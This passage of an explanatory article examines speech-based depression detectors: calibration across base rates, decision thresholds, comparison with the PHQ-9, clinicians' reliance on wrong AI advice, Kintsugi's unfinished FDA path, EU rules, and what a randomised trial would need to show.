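The detector still finds 63 of the 100 depressed people and raises about 160 false alarms, so a clinic that checked only the totals would notice nothing. It might not notice much among the flagged patients either, because the positive predictive values for men and women are close. But the detector misses a quarter of the depressed women and more than half of the depressed men. To see this, the clinic would have to assess some of the people the detector did not flag, which few clinics would do without a reason. On DAIC-WOZ the gap has appeared in both directions, so a clinic can't assume that the detector will miss more men than women.

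### What a score of 0.7 means

Many detectors give a probability as well as a flag. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match observed rates, so that seven in ten people who score 0.7 are depressed. Calibration is separate from ranking, which AUROC measures. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a score of 0.35 would then mean what 0.7 meant before.

A model that is well calibrated in one place can be badly calibrated in another simply because the base rate is different. If depression affects speech in the same way in both places, the correction is

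odds in the clinic = odds from the score × (odds of depression in the clinic ÷ odds in the training data).

A score of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 2.33. The odds of depression are 86 to 189, or 0.455, in E-DAIC and 0.111 in a clinic with a base rate of 10%. Corrected for the clinic's base rate, the patient's odds are 2.33 × 0.111 / 0.455 = 0.57, a probability of 36%. In a specialist clinic where half the patients are depressed, the same score would correspond to a probability of 84%.

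Balancing the classes during training, as DepAudioNet does, makes the problem worse. The model then learns from data in which half the examples come from depressed people, so an output of 0.7 corresponds to only a 21% chance of depression in a clinic where 10% of patients are depressed.

The same correction applies to groups within one clinic. If 12% of the women and 8% of the men are depressed, and an E-DAIC model doesn't factor gender into its scores, a score of 0.7 corresponds to about a 41% probability of depression for a woman and 31% for a man.

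The formula can't correct for a change in the scores themselves, such as the one that different tablets and rooms may have caused in Oldenburg. To correct for that, the clinic needs labelled recordings from many of its own patients. With 50 patients scoring around 0.7, the observed rate of depression would be accurate only to within about 13 percentage points, and in general practice it could take many hundreds of recordings to find 50 such patients.

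A clinic may also fail to notice that the model's predictions are poor. Wiley and colleagues found that the scores from Kintsugi's model had a similar distribution whether its AUROC was 0.71 or 0.51. However, a separate classifier could tell their recordings of pregnant women from the DAIC recordings with an AUROC of 0.88 or 0.89. Software could therefore warn a clinic that its recordings differ from those used in validation, but the warning wouldn't show whether the predictions were still good.

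### When is a flag worth acting on?

The answer depends on what the clinic does next. Let F be the cost of acting on someone who is not depressed and M the cost of failing to act on someone who is. If a patient's probability of depression is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is better when

p > F / (F + M).

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless action, the threshold for acting is a 10% probability of depression. In the example with a base rate of 10%, that probability is 28% for flagged patients and about 5% for unflagged ones, so the clinic should act only for flagged patients.

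When the detector is used to prompt a questionnaire, a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a patient's time, so F is small. If missing a case is 30 times as bad as handing out an unnecessary form, the threshold is about 3%. Even unflagged patients are above that threshold, so everyone should get the form and the detector changes nothing. It is useful only if the threshold lies between about 5% and 28%.

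If a clinic uses the prediction to order a waiting list, nobody is turned away, but moving one patient up delays others. The E-DAIC model had an AUROC of 0.77, so given one depressed and one non-depressed person, it would put the non-depressed person first about a quarter of the time. A list for depression treatment is harder to order, because nearly everyone on it is depressed and the model has to separate severe cases from moderate ones. The fused system of Tang and colleagues underestimated the scores of people with more severe depression, whom a service would want to see first.

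The base rate matters less when a clinician uses the prediction to monitor a patient whose diagnosis is already known, because the aim is to detect change. Clinicians commonly treat a five-point change on the PHQ-9 as meaningful. Tang and colleagues' system had a root mean square error of 4.13 points. If its errors on two recordings were independent, the error in the difference would be about 5.8 points, and a patient's score would have to change by more than 11 points before error alone became an unlikely explanation. The true threshold may be lower, because subtracting one score from the other removes any error that is the same in both, as when a model always scores a patient three points too high. Only repeated recordings of the same patients can show how much of the error cancels.

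A wrong diagnosis of depression can lead to needless medication and a lasting entry in a medical record, and it can stop a doctor looking for the real cause of the symptoms. If F and M are equal, the threshold for diagnosis is 50%, well above the 28% probability of depression in a flagged person.

### Why not just hand out the PHQ-9?

One argument for automated detection is that much depression goes unnoticed. Karlin and colleagues cite estimates that about half of people with depression in high-income countries are undetected, and 80–90% in low- and middle-income countries. They blame stigma, low screening rates, a shortage of clinicians and the tendency to attribute symptoms to age or physical illness. Kintsugi told US regulators in a presentation, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, that fewer than 4% of US primary care visits include screening. Its software would run during an ordinary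 phone or video appointment, analyse 20 seconds of speech and prompt the clinician to ask more.

The next table compares two detectors with the questionnaire among 1,000 patients, 100 of them depressed. The second row is based on Kintsugi's slides, which appear to require at least 75% for both sensitivity and specificity and to allow the tool to give no result for 35% of people. We assume for this row that depressed and non-depressed people are equally likely to get no result.

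| | Depressed people found | People wrongly flagged | No result | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-DAIC model | 63 | 162 | 0 | 28% |
| Kintsugi's minimum | 49 | 146 | 350 | 25% |
| PHQ-9, cut-off of 10 | 85 | 135 | 0 | 39% |

The comparison favors the E-DAIC model because its figures measure agreement with a questionnaire, while the other two rows use a diagnostic interview as the standard. Wiley and colleagues say that a screening aid would have to approach the accuracy of the PHQ-9 to be useful.

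Another advantage of the questionnaire is that its ninth question covers thoughts of death and self-harm, and an answer can lead to an urgent conversation that day. A voice score involves no such question, and Wiley and colleagues point out that a deployed system would need a separate way of handling suicide risk.

All this assumes that patients receive the form. If only 40 of the 1,000 patients, chosen at random, fill it in, it will identify three or four of the 100 depressed people. If a detector listened to all 1,000 and the 225 people it flagged then received the form, the form would identify far more. This is the strongest argument for the technology, and it holds even if the detector is only modestly accurate.

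The 4% figure probably exaggerates the gap because it counts visits, and a patient who goes to the doctor five times a year doesn't need screening at each one. Kintsugi claims that its tool would increase screening 15-fold even with 35% of results missing, but this compares the share of people who get a result (65% against 4%), not the share whose depression is detected. A practice that can record its calls, get patients' consent and install the software can presumably also text patients eight or nine questions.

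The detector would therefore be most useful for people who won't fill in a questionnaire or who hide their symptoms on it. There is little evidence on either group, since nearly all the models were trained on data from people who completed the questionnaire.

Better detection also adds work for a service that is short of clinicians. Karlin and colleagues report that fewer than 15% of people with serious behavioural health conditions receive minimally adequate treatment. A tool that finds more patients will help them only if clinicians have time to treat them, and following up the 162 false alarms takes some of that time.

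In the 2026 survey *Clinicians’ practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, 43% of clinicians were probably or definitely interested in AI decision support, 33% were not and 24% did not know enough to say. Those who already used rating scales often were slightly more interested. The correlation was weak (0.16), but it suggests that the clinicians who screen least may not be the first to adopt a detector.

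### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

Leaving the final decision to a clinician, as developers often propose in response to concerns about errors, protects patients only if clinicians can tell good advice from bad.

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested this with 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. Each chose an antidepressant for 17 short, invented cases. The researchers wrote recommendations for 12 of the cases, made a third of them wrong, and presented them all as the output of a machine-learning model. The other five cases had no recommendation. Five senior psychopharmacologists had rated each drug for each case as poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1), and the researchers used these ratings to score the clinicians' choices.

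| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |
| Wrong, with the patient details behind it | 0.262 |

Clinicians' scores rose slightly when the system's advice was correct, though the gain could be due to chance, and fell significantly when it was wrong. Over all 12 cases the two effects cancelled out, and clinicians scored 0.356 with the system and 0.357 without it. They would have scored 0.667 by following every recommendation, so they ignored much of the correct advice.

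The last row suggests that explanations won't necessarily solve the problem. In this condition, the wrong recommendations came with four details from the patient's history, much as LIME or SHAP might list the speech measurements behind a prediction. Clinicians scored significantly lower than with no advice, though not significantly lower than with other kinds of explanation. Their confidence hardly changed in any condition, so they apparently didn't notice that they were doing worse.

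The experiment was limited to measuring clinicians' agreement with five experts on invented patients, and choosing a drug is a different task from noticing depression. The researchers also presented each recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians could not learn how far to trust any one model.

Later work in mental health points to distrust of AI as well as over-reliance on it. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) gave 83 Canadian psychiatrists and trainees summaries of a patient's notes, along with recommendations for treating depression. All participants saw the same material, but half believed it came from AI and half believed another psychiatrist had written it. Those who believed AI had written the summaries rated them lower, whether or not the content was correct. They rated the treatment recommendations lower only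 when the advice was correct. The study measured opinions, not decisions, but it suggests that an AI label can make clinicians distrust good advice without making them more critical of bad advice.

Inexperienced clinicians may be more easily misled by a wrong prediction. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to assess children's records for autism, with and without software that marked relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. Accuracy was 57% with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the software was wrong, none of the trainees' decisions were right, compared with 67% of those by fully trained clinicians. The published percentages imply that this comparison rests on only four decisions by trainees and six by fully trained clinicians.

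A larger experiment from another specialty shows the effect more clearly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, so the readers had reason to trust the system.

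*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice (a commission error) from failing to act because the software gave no prompt (an omission error). With a depression detector, omission errors may be more dangerous. A false alarm usually leads to a conversation that can reveal the mistake, but nothing prompts a second look at someone the detector missed.

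Suppose clinicians alone would recognise 50 of 100 depressed patients, and their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If they act on every flag and use their own judgement on everyone else, they will find about 81. If they instead assume that unflagged patients are not depressed, they will find only the 63 that the detector flags. In this example, how clinicians use the tool matters more than any improvement in macro-F1 reported on these corpora. *SimClinician* (2025), a simulated testbed for psychologists who work with AI, similarly argues that when clinicians override or defer to a system often matters more than its AUROC, and that researchers have paid little attention to this. None of the four experiments showed clinicians a depression score based on speech.

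### The US regulator and the end of Kintsugi

No tool appears to have US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorisation for detecting depression from the voice. Kintsugi came closest but shut down before the FDA could decide.

According to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the FDA sorts mental health software into three groups: programs that are not medical devices, low-risk functions for which it chooses not to enforce the rules, and devices that need review before sale. It has authorised aids for assessing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and diagnosing autism. A new kind of diagnostic tool may need the De Novo pathway, which is for low- and moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. Officials said the main risks of such tools are inaccurate results, misinterpretation, delayed recognition of a crisis and inappropriate treatment.

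Kintsugi had four one-hour meetings with the agency between 2022 and 2025, on topics ranging from the choice of reference standard to how clinicians would use the tool. It also ran a blinded study that compared its model with the SCID-5, a diagnostic interview conducted by a clinician. The SCID-5 is a much better standard than the PHQ-8, but the slides don't include the model's sensitivity or specificity.

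In November 2025, Grace Chang, the company's founder, told the FDA's advisers that the company had yet to submit its De Novo application. A committee member asked how such a tool could distinguish conditions with similar symptoms, and Chang replied that acoustic markers capture physiological differences between them. Later evidence gives little support for this. When Wiley and colleagues ran the company's open model on pregnant women, its score correlated about equally with the depression and anxiety questions of the Edinburgh scale (0.22 and 0.19).

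Kintsugi had shut down by February 2026 without FDA clearance for its tool. Readers could easily think otherwise from Chang's announcement, *Kintsugi’s Next Chapter*, which says that the team "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance". Hart reports in *It’s not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* that the money ran out before the final submission. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, says in *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) that the company spent $16 million on regulatory work and never filed. The FDA therefore didn't reject the tool, and the company's closure is not evidence for or against the tool's accuracy.

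Chang blames slow feedback and rules suited to devices whose design stays fixed, and Hart adds that government shutdowns caused further delay. Innolitics, which sells help with FDA applications, argues that the cost pushes companies to call their products wellness tools or add a disclaimer that they are not for diagnosis. The article also reports that Pear Therapeutics went bankrupt in 2023 despite having three authorised digital treatments, with revenue of $12.7 million against expenses of $136 million. Insurers want to know whether a product improves care or saves money, which an accuracy study doesn't measure.

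Kintsugi released most of its technology for anyone to use. The release let Wiley and colleagues test the model independently, which outsiders can rarely do with a commercial product. An employer or insurer could also run the model on people's calls without clinical safeguards, though Chang told Hart that underuse was the more realistic risk. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, warned in the same article that open releases often lack the records of training and testing that regulators expect, so another company could not simply finish the application.

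Similar products remain on sale. In June 2026, Canary Speech (2026) announced that its voice-analysis product was available in Zoom's app marketplace for use during telehealth visits. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, counted 1,614 authorised AI devices on the FDA's list in September and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among them. This doesn't show whether any voice tools are authorised, because many of them are classifiers, not generative AI. Moen, who writes for the maker of a mental health app, also found no public action by the FDA since the November 2025 meeting.

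### European law

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, predicting or monitoring disease. Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An independent body must assess products in these classes before they are sold. A depression detector for clinics would normally fall under this rule, and if it could miss a patient's suicide risk, its maker would have trouble arguing for class IIa.

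The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for AI that is itself a medical device needing independent assessment, which it treats as high-risk. Developers must use training data that sufficiently represent the people the system is for, and must check the data for bias. Both would be hard to do with DAIC-WOZ alone. Developers must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware that they may rely on its output too much. The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028.

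The Act also bans AI that infers emotions from biometric data, such as the voice, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer who used an open model to look for low mood in staff calls could break this rule, although lawyers might dispute whether depression counts as an emotion.

### What a trial would have to show

No randomised trial appears to have tested whether a speech-based depression detector improves patients' health. Karlin and colleagues analysed old recordings, so their model could not affect anyone's care, and Kintsugi's study measured accuracy against the SCID-5. Kintsugi also quotes a 19-fold return on investment at one customer in its slides, but describes no comparison group.

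At the FDA meeting, Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research argued that AI devices for mental health should require randomised trials even under the De Novo pathway. Such a trial should include a group screened with only the PHQ-9, because a comparison with clinics that don't screen could show only that screening helps. Randomising whole clinics would be better than randomising patients, since a clinician who gets used to the tool may also treat patients in the control group differently. The main outcome should be patients' symptoms some months later, assessed by someone who doesn't know which group they were in. The analysis must keep patients for whom the tool gives no result.

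Such a trial would be large. Suppose 30% of depressed patients recover under usual care, and being flagged raises this to 40%. If the detector flags 63% of depressed patients, recovery among all of them rises to only about 36%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group would need roughly 870 depressed patients, which means about 8,700 patients per group if 10% are depressed. Randomising clinics instead of individual patients would require even more. A smaller trial could still measure how many people the tool brings into treatment, and whether clinicians overlook depression more often in patients it doesn't flag.

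Researchers already have reporting standards for each stage:

- TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or validate a prediction model.
- STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy.
- DECIDE-AI covers early use with real clinicians and patients.
- SPIRIT-AI covers trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI covers the results of randomised trials.

Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should state which version of the software they tested, how they handled poor or missing recordings, how the output contributed to the clinician's decision, and what errors the system made. A paper can follow every item and still describe a poor detector, but readers would have enough information to recognize that it is poor.
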